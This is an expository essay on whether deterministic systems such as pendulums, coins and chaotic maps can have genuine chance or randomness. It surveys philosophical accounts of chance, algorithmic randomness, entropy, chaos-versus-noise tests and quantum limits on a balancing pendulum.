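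Evidence is admissible if it affects your belief in the outcome only by affecting your beliefs about its chance. Lewis gives no complete definition, but he counts information about what has happened up to time t as generally admissible, however detailed or hard to discover. He also counts information about how chances depend on what has happened. The witness's report is inadmissible because it reveals the result directly.

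Someone who is unsure what the chance of an event is should average the possible chances, weighting each by how likely they think it is. Lewis imagines someone who gives 27% to the chance of heads being 50%, 22% to its being 35%, and 51% to its being 80%. That person's degree of belief in heads should be 0.27 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.8, or 62%, although none of the possible chances is 62%. A forecaster's 62% for the pendulum flipping can work in the same way. She is 62% sure that the chance of a flip is one and 38% sure that it is zero.

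Combining the two sorts of admissible information gives a formula for chance:

Chₜ(A) = C(A | HₜL),

where Hₜ is the complete history of the world up to time t and L is its laws. The chance of an outcome is therefore how strongly a reasonable person would believe in it if they knew everything about the past and the laws. For the pendulum, Hₜ includes the exact angles and angular velocities, and L includes the laws of motion. Together they imply either that the rod will flip or that it won't. Anyone who knew them would be certain, so the chance is one or zero.

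The difficulty also arises when knowledge is incomplete. If the chance of a flip were 62% and you knew it, measuring the present angles more precisely shouldn't change your belief, because facts about the present are admissible. But it should change your belief, just as timing the ball improves a forecast at roulette.

In an undetermined process, chances change as events unfold. Lewis describes someone who explores a labyrinth by tossing a coin at every turning. At 11:00 this person may have a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. After some bad luck the chance falls to 26% at 11:30, and by 11:45 it has risen to 78%. By contrast, the chance that a deterministic pendulum will flip at a given time is one or zero from the moment of release, and only the forecaster's belief changes.

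Lewis did think real coin tosses have chances, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds between the coin and the air that form and break by chance. His argument rules out chances only for coins and pendulums that really are deterministic.

### Chance and possibility

In *Deterministic Chance?*, Schaffer (2007) argues that something counts as chance only if it has the right connections to belief, possibility, time, the intrinsic features of the set-up, laws and causation. He concludes that in a deterministic world, only a function whose values are all ones and zeros has all six connections. As Glynn sets out the argument, any value in between would break the connections to belief (the Principal Principle), possibility and laws.

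Schaffer connects chance to possibility by proposing that if an outcome has a chance above zero at time t, it must happen in some possible world with the same laws and the same history up to t. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone.

Suppose the pendulum's rod is not going to flip. For a flip to have a 62% chance, there would have to be a possible world with the same past and the same laws in which the rod flips. Determinism rules this out, so the chance of a flip is zero. If the rod is going to flip, then by the same reasoning the chance of no flip is zero, so the chance of a flip is one. In *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics*, List and Pivato (2015) make the more general claim that in a deterministic system, an event is possible at a given time only if it is necessary at that time.

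This argument doesn't mention belief, so it avoids any dispute over which evidence is admissible. But it depends on keeping the laws the same. An earlier version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Basic Chance Principle, requires a possible world with the same past and the same chance, but not the same laws. Glynn points out that a deterministic system can satisfy this version, because the mechanics of the other world could be indeterministic. Schaffer's version still seems closer to what people normally mean. When we ask whether a pendulum could flip, we mean under the laws that actually govern it.

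Schaffer's condition about laws is that the past and the laws must together imply the chance. He says that deterministic laws imply what will happen and supply no chances between 0 and 1.

### Probabilities as laws of nature

Compatibilists believe that some events in a deterministic world have chances strictly between zero and one. They can cite statistical mechanics in support. This theory explains the behaviour of heat by the motion of particles, and in its classical form those particles obey deterministic laws. Loewer (2004), in *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, counts it among the fundamental theories that posit objective probabilities.

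Loewer's case builds on Lewis's own theory of laws, which compares all the true summaries of everything that ever happens. The best summary is the one that best balances simplicity, informativeness and giving a high probability to the actual course of events. The laws are the regularities it contains, and the chances are whatever its probabilistic laws imply. According to Glynn, Loewer argued in 2001 that the best summary of a Newtonian world has three parts, which the philosopher David Albert had proposed: the laws of motion, the statement that the universe began in a low-entropy (highly ordered) state, and a uniform probability distribution over the exact states it could have started in. The distribution adds a great deal of information but little length, so Loewer thinks it "earns its status as a law".

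Suppose someone describes a pendulum by giving its angles to the nearest degree and its angular velocities to the nearest degree per second. Many exact states fit this description. Suppose 62% of them, by volume in phase space, lead to a flip within five seconds. On Loewer's account, the chance of a flip given this description is presumably about 62%, because the distribution should be nearly even across such a small range of states. That chance follows from a law and doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

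According to Glynn, Schaffer replies that a summary would be more informative if it gave the exact initial state of the universe instead of the probability distribution. It would then imply every detail of history and need no probabilities. It is unclear how much simplicity would be lost. The philosopher Carl Hoefer asked in 2007 whether the exact state makes a summary longer by one statement, by an infinite amount or by something in between, and Lewis's theory includes no rule for deciding this. Writing out an exact state would normally take infinitely many digits, so the loss looks large. Glynn adds that Schaffer's summary omits some general information, such as what to expect of any pendulum that fits a given rounded description.

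### Chances at different levels

Hoefer also replied to the argument from the Principal Principle. If the exact state and the laws imply that the rod will flip, they give information about the flip directly, not through its chance. The witness's report was inadmissible for the same reason. Hoefer therefore treats the exact state and the laws together as inadmissible, which allows the rounded pendulum's chance to be 62%.

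We can't tell from the principle alone who is right, because whether the exact state is admissible depends on what the chance is. The exact state is inadmissible if the chance is 62%, since it is then evidence about the outcome that bypasses the chance, but admissible if the chance is one, since it then reveals the chance. Lewis avoided this circle by treating facts about the past as admissible, except in strange cases such as visits from time travellers. Hoefer needs a much larger exception, one that covers the ordinary positions of two rods.

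Glynn justifies the exception by making chance relative to a level of description. He gives the example of crossing two pea plants that each carry one dominant and one recessive version of the genes for shape and colour. Under Mendel's laws of inheritance, the offspring has a 3/16 chance of having round, green peas. If the world is Newtonian, the exact state of the plants' particles already determines the result, so the chance at the level of mechanics is one or zero. Glynn accepts both numbers because he thinks an event can have different chances at different levels, just as it can at different times. Each level has its own laws, and the principles about belief and possibility should use only the laws of the level in question.

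The pendulum would then have a 62% chance of a flip at the level of rounded angles, and a chance of either 0% or 100% at the level of exact states. However, Glynn's chances come from laws, and nobody has laws for pendulum angles rounded to the nearest degree. The formula that gives a pendulum's average flip rate from its energy is a better candidate for a higher-level law.

Glynn also uses causation to argue against Schaffer. Causes usually raise the chances of their effects, but a push can't raise the chance of a flip if that chance is already one. This is less troubling than it sounds, since Schaffer could reply that the push caused the flip because the rod would not have flipped without it. That explanation doesn't involve chance.

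Glynn's proposal has a gap. He restricts the laws to one level but keeps the complete, exact history. Someone who knew every past motion in full detail could work out the laws of mechanics from them, and would then no longer have a 62% degree of belief in the flip.

### Rounding the pendulum's history

List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, close this gap by making the history coarse as well. Their example is a system whose state is a single number. Five exact histories run for 25 steps, and each exact past has only one future. When the states are rounded to the nearest whole number, the five histories are identical for nine steps and then separate, so one rounded past leads to several futures.

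The same can happen with two pendulums whose rounded angles match for a while before one flips and the other doesn't. List and Pivato would call the pendulum indeterministic at the level of the rounded description. A 62% chance of a flip then satisfies both the Principal Principle and the possibility principle, because the same complete rounded past can be followed by a flip or by no flip. List and Pivato consider it a category mistake to ask for this chance given the exact state, because exact states don't belong to the rounded description.

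Their main example is the tent map, which replaces a number s with 2s if s is at most ½ and with 2 − 2s otherwise. Suppose someone records only whether the number is in the lower half (A) or the upper half (B). Every sequence of As and Bs is possible, and all sequences of the same length come from starting intervals of equal size. The natural chance of A is therefore one half at every step, whatever came before. A finer record still involves chances. With four or eight equal intervals, each interval has two possible successors, each with a chance of one half.

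A pendulum is harder to treat this way because it moves continuously. If the rounded history includes the exact moment when an angle changes from 30 to 31 degrees, we know that the true angle at that moment is 30.5 degrees. A handful of such times would usually be enough to work out the exact state, and every chance would again be one or zero. The description therefore has to be coarse in time too, for instance by giving the rounded angles only ten times a second.

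The chances also depend on how finely someone rounds. For example, a flip may follow from 62% of the states that agree to the nearest degree, but from 90% of those that agree to the nearest tenth of a degree. List and Pivato can accept this because they claim only that a chance is objective relative to its level. They add that this would hold even if people chose the level purely because of their own limitations.

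According to Glynn, Schaffer regards such probabilities as epistemic. That is a natural description of the rounded pendulum, since the rounding hides facts that settle whether the rod will flip. List and Pivato object that this blurs an important difference. The probability that two dice will both land on one is 1/36. If someone has already thrown them behind a screen, the probability for a person who can't see them is also 1/36. Complete knowledge of the past at the everyday level would settle how the hidden dice landed, but not how the next throw will land. The difference is real, but Schaffer can accept it and still say that both numbers express ignorance, and that looking behind a screen is much easier than measuring the exact motion of two dice.

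### Norton's dome

If chance requires an open future, it is tempting to think that an open future is enough for chance. The philosopher John Norton found a counterexample in ordinary Newtonian mechanics. Norton, in *The Dome*, imagines a small mass at rest on top of a frictionless dome. At a distance r from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has dropped by a height

h = (2/(3g)) × r^(3/2).

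With this shape, gravity accelerates the mass outwards at a rate of √r, so that

d²r/dt² = √r.

One solution is that the mass stays at the top for ever. But for any time T, there is another:

r(t) = 0 until T, and r(t) = (t − T)⁴/144 after T.

Differentiating this twice gives (t − T)²/12, which equals √r, so the motion obeys Newton's second law at every moment. The mass can sit still for a day or a thousand years and then slide off in any direction, although nothing around it has changed. With r in metres and t in seconds, it moves 7 millimetres in the first second after T and a metre in about three and a half. At time T the mass is still at the top, with no force on it and no acceleration, so it doesn't need a push.

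A pendulum standing exactly upright and at rest can't start like this. For a small lean, its acceleration is proportional to the lean, and an exponentially growing lean that starts at exactly zero stays at zero. On the dome, the acceleration is proportional to √r, which is far larger than r when r is tiny. Norton explains the difference by running the motion backwards. If someone slides the mass up the dome at just the right speed, it reaches the top in a finite time and stops there. The reverse of that motion is a spontaneous start. On a hemisphere the climb would take for ever, as would a pendulum's approach to upright.

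Newton's laws don't determine when the mass starts to move or in which direction, and they give no probabilities for either. The dome is symmetrical, so it would be natural to treat all directions as equally probable. The same approach fails for time, because if the mass were equally likely to start in each of infinitely many seconds, each second would need a probability of zero, and the probabilities could not add up to one. We could instead suppose that the mass behaves like a radioactive atom, with a probability of exp(−t/τ) of still being at the top after a time t, where τ is the average wait. But Norton points out that nothing about the dome, the mass or gravity determines τ, so it could be a second or a century.

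In a journal article also called *The Dome*, Norton (2008) rejects the objections that the example uses an incomplete version of Newtonian physics, is "unphysical" or relies on illegitimate idealisations. Nobody could build the dome, because real surfaces are made of atoms. But the example still shows that laws can leave several futures open without giving probabilities for them, which is all it needs to show.

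Indeterminism alone therefore doesn't produce chance. The mass's start is undetermined, but without probabilities it isn't intrinsically random.

The dome also weakens the case for higher-level chances. Rounding a pendulum's history can show that several futures are open at that level, but not how probable they are. List and Pivato acknowledge that even their tent map is compatible with many other sets of chances, and prefer equal chances for reasons of symmetry. The rounded pendulum's 62% likewise depends on choosing to count equal volumes of phase space equally.

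### Whether a chance can be relative to a level

Schaffer and the compatibilists can agree that the pendulum's exact state determines whether it will flip, and that someone who knows only the rounded angles should be 62% confident that it will. They disagree about whether a chance can be relative to a level of description.

Glynn's comparison with time supports the idea that chances may differ between levels, but the comparison isn't perfect. Chances change over time because more has happened, whereas they change between levels only because one description of the same facts is more detailed. Glynn also finds it plausible that someone who knew the exact state and all the laws should follow the chance of one or zero rather than the 62%. Those who side with Schaffer can take this as a reason to think that the 62% was only a substitute for missing knowledge.

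A compatibilist can answer that any chance might turn out to have a deterministic level beneath it. List and Pivato prove that every indeterministic system could arise from a more detailed deterministic one. Each exact state could contain a book recording all of history, past and future, and a clock marking the current page, while the coarse description includes only what is on that page. They don't suggest that the world is really like this. But if physicists ever found a deterministic level beneath radioactive decay, Schaffer would have to say that an atom's chance of decaying had always been zero or one. List and Pivato could say that atoms still had chances between zero and one at the higher level, as the rounded pendulum does.

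## Randomness as unpredictability or lack of pattern, and whether data can reveal it

Someone who accepts that the next flip of a deterministic pendulum has a chance of either one or zero can still call the pendulum random, meaning that it is unpredictable or that the record of its flips lacks a pattern. Philosophers and mathematicians have defined both meanings exactly, and a deterministic system can satisfy either definition.

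### Evidence that makes no difference

The philosopher Antony Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, proposes that an event is random if the available evidence makes no difference to its probability:

P(event | theory and current evidence) = P(event | theory).

The theory here is the best one available to the people making the prediction, given their instruments and computing power. Suppose a forecaster measures a double pendulum while it is moving chaotically. Without the measurement, she would give a 50% probability to the outer rod being on the left at any later time. With it, she can be almost certain where the rod will be in a tenth of a second, so its position then isn't random for her. But she still gives a 50% probability to the rod being on the left in a minute, so on Eagle's account, which side it will be on then is random.

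Eagle calls an event unpredictable whenever theory and evidence do not make it certain, and random only in the extreme case where the evidence is useless. In *In What Sense is the Kolmogorov-Sinai Entropy a Measure for Chaotic Behaviour?*, the philosopher Roman Frigg (2004) requires less, calling an event random if "there is no way to predict its occurrence with certainty". For a bettor who films the ball, the winning number at roulette is random by Frigg's definition but not by Eagle's, because the film slightly improves the bettor's odds. Frigg's definition also counts an event with a probability of 99.9% as random, which is further from how people normally use the word.

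Eagle's main argument is that scientists already use "random" in his sense. Geneticists often assume that mating is random, meaning that an animal's choice of mate doesn't depend on the gene they are studying. They call human mating random for blood group but not for height, without checking whether quantum events were involved. In a thought experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher, a woman claims she can taste whether the milk went into the cup before the tea. The experimenters give her eight cups, four of each kind, in an order that must be random to her, although they know it.

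Eagle accepts that randomness depends on the predictor, so almost everything is random for a fungus and perhaps nothing is for Laplace's demon. But randomness is not just a matter of opinion, because once we fix the theory, the instruments and the computing power, there is a fact about whether the evidence helps with prediction, and people can get it wrong.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson suggested a harder case, in which a weak chess player can't foresee a much stronger opponent's moves. Those moves are surely not random. One of Eagle's replies is that randomness depends on what a whole community can predict, and the opponent belongs to the community and can predict his own play. This fits badly with the tea test, because the experimenters belong to the same community as the woman and know the order of the cups. A simpler reply is that even a weak player foresees the obvious moves, so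 the position on the board affects the probabilities. We can then accept that this kind of randomness is relative to a particular person's evidence.

### Records without a short description

In *Algorithmic Chaos*, the computer scientist Paul Vitányi uses a coin example to show that ordinary probability theory gives us no way to call an individual sequence random. If someone claims to have a fair coin and then tosses a hundred heads in a row, we would suspect the coin. But its owner can answer that a fair coin produces every sequence of a hundred results with the same probability, 1/2¹⁰⁰, and that one of them had to come up.

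A hundred heads are special because they have a short description. In the 1960s the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, among others, defined the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. On this definition, a sequence of binary digits is random if no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The choice of programming language matters little for long sequences, because switching languages changes the complexity by at most a fixed number of digits.

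Most sequences are random in this sense. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of 1,000 binary digits but fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ programs shorter than 980 digits, so fewer than one sequence in a million can be produced by a program more than 20 digits shorter than itself.

However, no program can calculate the complexity of every sequence. If one could, we could write another short program that used it to search for a million-digit sequence with a complexity of at least a million, and print the first one it found. This short program would print a sequence that no short program can print, which is a contradiction. So although we can show that a sequence isn't random by finding a shorter program that prints it, we have no general way to show that a sequence is random.

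Richard von Mises, who took probabilities to be long-run frequencies, proposed that an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s is random if no betting system can exploit it. Someone who uses only the earlier digits to choose when to bet should find 1s no more often than they occur overall. In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville found a flaw in this definition. He showed that for any list of such systems, there is a sequence that none of them can exploit, but in which the share of 1s approaches a half without ever dropping below it, so a gambler who bets on 1 every time never falls behind.

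Per Martin-Löf solved this problem in 1966 by requiring a random sequence to pass every test of a very broad kind. Each test must be one that a computer can carry out, and it looks for a feature that fair coin tosses have zero probability of showing, such as a 1 in every seventh place forever. Claus-Peter Schnorr later proved that the sequences that pass are exactly those whose opening stretches no program can shorten by more than some fixed number of digits, provided that programs must mark their own ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the agreement between these two quite different definitions as suggestive evidence that they capture the ordinary idea of a random sequence, though rival definitions pick out slightly different sequences.

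Eagle objects that a biased coin seems no less random than a fair one. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, a program can shorten a long record of its tosses to about 72% of its length. One repair is to compare the record's complexity with the complexity we would expect from the coin's probabilities, but then we need to know those probabilities before we can judge whether the record is random.

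### Coin tosses from the baker's map

The baker's map, which stretches, cuts and stacks a square, shows how a deterministic rule can produce such a record. Write a point's horizontal position as a binary fraction, 0.p₁p₂p₃…, and its height as another, 0.q₁q₂q₃…. One step changes these to

0.p₂p₃p₄… and 0.p₁q₁q₂….

As in the doubling map, the horizontal digits move one place to the left. The digit that drops off, p₁, is 0 if the point was in the left half and 1 if it was in the right half. It becomes the first digit of the height, because points from the right half end up on top. For example:

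| Step | Horizontal position | Height | Half of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1011 | 0.01 | right |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.101 | left |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.0101 | right |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.10101 | right |

If we write 1 for right and 0 for left, the record is 1011, which is the list of digits in the starting position.

All the points that produce a given record of n steps start in a single vertical strip whose width is 1/2ⁿ that of the square. If the starting density is uniform, the 2ⁿ possible records are therefore equally probable, as they are for n tosses of a fair coin. As with the doubling map, the results so far don't help to predict the next one.

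Almost every single starting point behaves the same way, where "almost every" means that the exceptions have a total length of zero. Émile Borel proved in 1909 that in almost every number between 0 and 1, each block of binary digits appears as often as it would in coin tosses. For example, the digit 1 appears half the time and the block 01 a quarter of the time. Almost every starting point also gives a record that is random by Martin-Löf's definition.

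The exceptions include any starting position whose digits a program can print. A point that starts one third of the way across alternates between left and right forever. A subtler exception is the position whose digits list the whole numbers in binary: 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. Every block of digits appears in it with the frequency expected in a random sequence, yet anyone who spots the rule can predict the rest.

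Vitányi proves that for almost all starting points, no computable rule for guessing the next result from the earlier ones is right more than half the time in the long run. If a rule were right 60% of the time, its list of hits and misses would be unbalanced, so a program could shorten the list by about 3%. The original results can be worked out from the rule and the list, so they would have a shortened description too, which is impossible if they are random.

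All of this disorder comes from the starting position, which already contains infinitely many digits, and each step of the map brings out one more. Vitányi observes that choosing the starting position uniformly at random amounts to tossing a fair coin for every digit. Eagle's Stanford Encyclopedia entry uses the baker's map as an example of randomness without chance, because at most the first state could have come about by chance and all the others follow from it. To explain why a real system produces a disorderly record, we therefore have to explain why its starting state was typical, which brings back the circularity objection to deriving probabilities from dynamics.

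After n steps, the first n binary digits of the height record the last n results, most recent first. Someone who knew every past result would know the height exactly and still have no information about the next result. For that person, each result is random by Eagle's definition. But someone who can measure the horizontal position to ten binary digits, or about a thousandth of the square's width, knows the next ten results.

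### Pseudorandom generators

Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that turns a short number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The seed often comes from the computer's clock. The sequence from one popular generator, the Mersenne Twister, repeats only after 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 numbers.

The generator's program and seed together describe the whole sequence, so a very long sequence is far from random by Kolmogorov's definition. If the seed has 32 binary digits, the generator can produce only about 4.3 billion different sequences, however long they are, whereas a thousand coin tosses can turn out in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways. The baker's map uses a new digit of its starting point for every result, but the generator keeps reworking the same few digits.

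Eagle thinks the numbers can still be genuinely random for someone who can't discover the seed. He rejects a sharp division between real and "pseudo" randomness because both support the same statistical conclusions. Treating the numbers as random is reasonable for a doctor assigning patients to treatments, but it would be reckless for someone encrypting messages, since an opponent may work hard to recover the seed.

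### Measuring how much a system surprises us

Most systems are neither as orderly as a clock nor as disorderly as coin tosses, so it helps to have a measure of how unpredictable a system is. Kolmogorov and his student Yakov Sinai introduced one in the late 1950s. Divide the phase space into a finite number of cells and record which cell the system is in at each step. Let P(C) be the probability of a "word" C, meaning a particular series of m cells. The uncertainty about the word is

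Hₘ = −Σ P(C) log₂ P(C),

where the sum runs over all possible words. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin. As m grows, the difference Hₘ₊₁ − Hₘ approaches the average uncertainty about the next cell for someone who knows the whole past record. This depends on the choice of cells. With a single cell that covers the whole phase space, for example, there is never any uncertainty. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is the upper limit over all possible choices of cells.

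If the cells for the baker's map are the left and right halves of the square, each of the 2ᵐ words has probability 1/2ᵐ. Then Hₘ is m bits, and the uncertainty about the next cell is one bit per step, the most that any choice of cells gives.

Under certain conditions, the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy equals the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents, a result known as Pesin's theorem. The baker's map has one positive exponent, ln 2, or one bit per step. Atmanspacher cautions that real systems may not meet the conditions, in which case the entropy can be smaller than the sum. A double pendulum also has only one positive exponent. If it is 3 per second and Pesin's theorem applies, the entropy is 3/ln 2, or about 4.3 bits per second. Someone who notes which side the outer rod is on every ten seconds then records at most one bit each time, while the motion generates about 43 bits between observations.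 This helps to explain why the resulting list can look like coin tosses.

Brudno's theorem relates entropy to complexity. The shortest program that prints the record of cells grows at each step by an average amount equal to the entropy. This holds for almost every path of a suitable system, provided the cells are well chosen. Printing the record of a million steps of the baker's map therefore takes a program of about a million digits. Regular motion has zero entropy, so the program grows much more slowly than the record.

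Frigg adds a third connection by proving that, for systems that preserve volume in phase space, the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy equals the measure of uncertainty that engineers use for messages, if we treat volume as probability. When this entropy is positive, we can divide phase space into cells so that, however long we have watched the system, we can't on average be certain which cell it will enter next. Frigg concludes from this and Brudno's theorem that randomness in a process and randomness in its record go together in chaotic systems. The philosopher Peter Smith had argued that only the records are random, because the processes are deterministic. Frigg replies that unpredictability arises only when we describe a system by cells, and at that level the process is random too.

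Eagle points out that a random process can produce an orderly record, such as a thousand heads. Positive entropy also matches randomness less closely than Frigg's conclusion suggests, because the record can still have a pattern. If a system has two cells and an entropy of 0.01 bits per step, we can predict almost every step, and a program can compress its record to about a hundredth of its length.

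### When the past stops mattering

In *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, Werndl (2009) asks what kind of unpredictability is unique to chaotic systems among deterministic systems. She rejects the existing answers and proposes that in a chaotic system, all sufficiently distant past events are almost irrelevant to the probability of any present event. This is the property called mixing, expressed in terms of probability, and she argues that mixing can also serve as the definition of chaos.

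Loss of predictability alone wouldn't be new. Suppose we know the energy of a single frictionless pendulum only roughly. Its period depends on its energy, so we gradually lose track of where it is in its swing. But from yesterday's measurement we still know roughly how high it swings, so past measurements always remain relevant to some questions about it.

In the baker's map, we can work out exactly when old information stops being useful. Suppose we know only the first three digits of a point's initial horizontal position. After three steps, those digits have moved into the height, so they no longer help us predict whether the point is on the left or the right, but they still help with questions about its height. After k + 3 steps, they have moved past the first k digits of the height and don't help us predict those either. Old information stays useful longer for more detailed questions,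 but for any finite level of detail it eventually stops being useful.

Werndl's word "almost" matters because in many mixing systems the influence of the past shrinks without ever reaching zero, so their behaviour never strictly meets Eagle's definition of randomness. Werndl compares her proposal to his and relaxes it for practical purposes.

A frictionless double pendulum doesn't mix completely, so it satisfies her condition at best within the chaotic region at a single energy.

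### Telling chaos from noise

Chaotic systems can produce the same statistics as coin tosses, which raises the question of whether we can tell the two apart from data. One test is to see how the entropy changes as the readings become finer. We divide the possible readings into boxes of width ε and calculate the entropy per reading, h(ε). The table compares the doubling map with noise consisting of independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, one at each step.

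| Width of the boxes | Doubling map | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1/8 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| 1/1,024 | 1 bit | 10 bits |

With boxes of width 1/1,024, each reading gives ten binary digits. In the doubling map, only one digit is new because the other nine were already in the previous reading, while in the noise all ten are new. As ε shrinks, the entropy therefore levels off for deterministic chaos but grows without limit for typical noise with continuous values. For regular motion it is zero. Caprara and Vulpiani see the levelling off as evidence that the entropy is a property of the system itself and not of our limited observations.

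The test needs a great many very fine readings. A million readings can contain at most a million different groups of m consecutive readings, so the estimated uncertainty Hₘ can never exceed log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. With boxes of width 1/1,024, three readings of pure noise carry 30 bits, so almost every group of three appears only once in the data. Such a group has only one observed successor, which makes the noise look deterministic.

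Instrument errors add noise, so the measured entropy starts to rise below a certain box width even if the system is deterministic. If tiny random kicks disturb a chaotic system, the entropy rises only when the boxes are smaller than the effect of the kicks. So even if the entropy stays level down to the finest available readings, it might still rise at smaller widths.

In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved a theorem that lets us look for determinism without measuring a system's whole state. If the states of a deterministic system fill a smooth space with d dimensions, then 2d + 1 successive readings of almost any smoothly varying quantity are normally enough to identify the state. For a double pendulum of known energy, d is 3, so seven successive readings of the outer rod's angle should be enough. We could then look for earlier moments with nearly the same seven readings and check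 whether the motion continued in nearly the same way.

Takens's theorem assumes determinism, though, so it can't show that a system is deterministic. It also assumes exact readings and doesn't specify how many we need. Finding a past state that matches the present one to within a hundredth of the range in each of three dimensions takes about a million readings. In 20 dimensions, it takes about 10⁴⁰. If no close match turns up, we can't tell whether the system is random or merely complicated. The output of a good pseudorandom generator would look like noise in any realistic amount of data, although the generator is deterministic.

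### Two explanations for the same data

Even unlimited data may not settle the question. Suppose someone can measure the height of a point in the baker's map exactly, but can see nothing else. At each step, the map halves the height and then either adds 1/2 or leaves it alone, depending on the unseen digit p₁. If the starting density is uniform, each outcome has probability 1/2, whatever the earlier heights were. A process with no hidden digits, in which an undetermined coin toss chooses between the same two heights at each step, would produce every possible record of heights with the same probability as the baker's map does.

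The entropy test also fails on this example. The entropy of the undetermined process stays at one bit per step however fine the readings are, because each new height adds only one new digit. It levels off as it does for chaos, so the test can recognise many kinds of continuous noise but not intrinsic randomness in general.

Takens's theorem doesn't apply to the height, which is one of the rare exceptions. Past heights contain no information about p₁, however many we know. Someone who could also measure the horizontal position exactly would soon see that it determines what happens next.

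Mathematicians have proved much more general results of this kind. In 1991 Donald Ornstein and Benjamin Weiss showed that for some strongly chaotic systems, such as a frictionless ball on a billiard table with a round obstacle, a random process can match the motion to any chosen precision, except in a tiny fraction of cases. The random process stays in one state for a fixed time and then jumps to another by chance. Werndl showed separately that many chaotic systems still appear random at every finite precision. Conversely, a deterministic system can reproduce a random process if its state already lists the results, as List and Pivato showed with their book of history.

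Caprara and Vulpiani describe an argument by the physicist Nico van Kampen about whether the whole world is deterministic. Suppose world A is not deterministic. In world B, every event exactly copies one that happened in A a million years earlier, so a deterministic rule fixes everything in B. People in B have the same experiences as their originals in A, so no observation they make could reveal which kind of world they live in.

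World B is deterministic only in a strained sense, because predicting anything in it requires A's history. But the argument works, as it does for the baker's map, because a deterministic rule can reproduce any history if it has a long enough list to read from. Suppes, drawing on Ornstein and Weiss, concluded that for many phenomena no evidence could decide between a deterministic theory and an indeterministic one.

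### What theory and experiments add

Two models can fit the same data without being equally believable. With Ornstein and Weiss's method, we need a new random process each time we want more precision, whereas a single deterministic model covers every level of precision. Newton's laws also apply to far more than the recorded data. From the equations for the double pendulum, we can calculate how its motion would change if we shortened a rod or doubled a mass. If we had instead fitted a random process to a record of left and right, we would have to fit it again. Van Kampen's copied world is even less believable, because its rule explains nothing that A's history didn't already contain.

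A defender of Suppes can reply that these are reasons to prefer a theory, and that a convenient theory may still be false. This is true, but it applies to almost every conclusion in science. For example, nobody could strictly refute the theory that all the evidence for dinosaurs is a coincidence.

We can also intervene on a source instead of only observing its output. If we reset a pseudorandom generator to the same seed, it produces the same numbers again, which an undetermined source would almost never do. If we could set the horizontal position in the baker's map with a precision of ten binary digits, we could choose the next ten results, but the undetermined process with the same statistics has no state that we could set to fix its results.

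The corresponding experiment for a double pendulum is to release it many times from nearly the same state, then repeat this with ever more careful releases. If the motion is deterministic and errors grow exponentially at a rate of 3 per second, each tenfold improvement should keep the motions close for about another 0.77 seconds. If random kicks disturb the pendulum, the gains will stop once the differences between releases are smaller than the effect of the kicks.

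Such a limit wouldn't prove that the kicks were intrinsically random, since draughts and vibrations would have the same effect. The experimenters would have to remove those disturbances, for instance with a vacuum chamber and a heavier table, and see whether the limit moved. If they found no limit, they could conclude only that any kicks were too small to detect even with their most careful releases.

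## Whether pendulums and coins are deterministic at all

Even a pendulum in a perfect vacuum on a perfectly steady table would consist of atoms, which obey quantum mechanics. Most physicists see little conflict between this and calling the pendulum deterministic. As *Quantum Random Number Generator (QRNG)* (2025) describes the usual contrast, a coin toss follows classical laws and is unpredictable only because small differences at the start strongly affect the outcome, whereas quantum events are inherently random.

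There are two arguments that pendulums and coins are not deterministic. One is that chaos magnifies quantum uncertainty until it affects how visible objects move. The other is that classical mechanics was never deterministic, because no physical quantity has infinitely many exact digits.

### How long a double pendulum could balance

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents a pendulum from being exactly upright and exactly at rest. If Δφ is the spread of an angle and Δp the spread of the matching angular momentum, then

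Δφ × Δp ≥ ħ/2,

where ħ is about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Near the upright position, the double pendulum's fast mode magnifies errors at a rate α of 5.8 per second for 1 m rods. In this mode the outer rod leans √2 times as far as the inner one, in the opposite direction. *Planar Pendulums in Complex Coordinates* (2026) gives this ratio for a hanging pendulum, and it stays the same when both rods stand upright. A single angle, the lean φ of the inner rod, therefore describes the whole mode. With 1 kg masses, its moment of inertia I is (4 − 2√2) kg m², or about 1.17.

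If the lean starts at φ₀ and changes at a rate ω₀, then

φ(t) = ½(φ₀ + ω₀/α) exp(αt) + ½(φ₀ − ω₀/α) exp(−αt).

The second term soon vanishes. To balance the pendulum for as long as possible, we need the first term to start small, but a narrower spread of angles means a wider spread of speeds. Harvard's *Balancing a pencil* (2002) finds the best compromise for a pencil, and the same method works here. The growing part of the lean then has a spread of

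½√(ħ/(Iα)) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ radian.

At 5.8 per second, this reaches 1 radian in about 7 seconds. Making both masses a thousand times heavier would add only 0.6 seconds.

The estimate assumes that there is no friction, air or vibration, that the growth stays exponential up to 1 radian, and that the errors in angle and speed are independent. Parrikar (2009), in *Tipping time of a quantum rod*, warns that careless use of the uncertainty principle can give wrong tipping times. In principle, someone could prepare the pendulum so that whenever it leans right, it is also moving left at almost exactly the speed that would bring it to the top. This would make the growing part of the error smaller and the part that dies away larger. Reducing the growing part a thousandfold would add another 1.2 seconds, so 7 seconds is not a strict limit.

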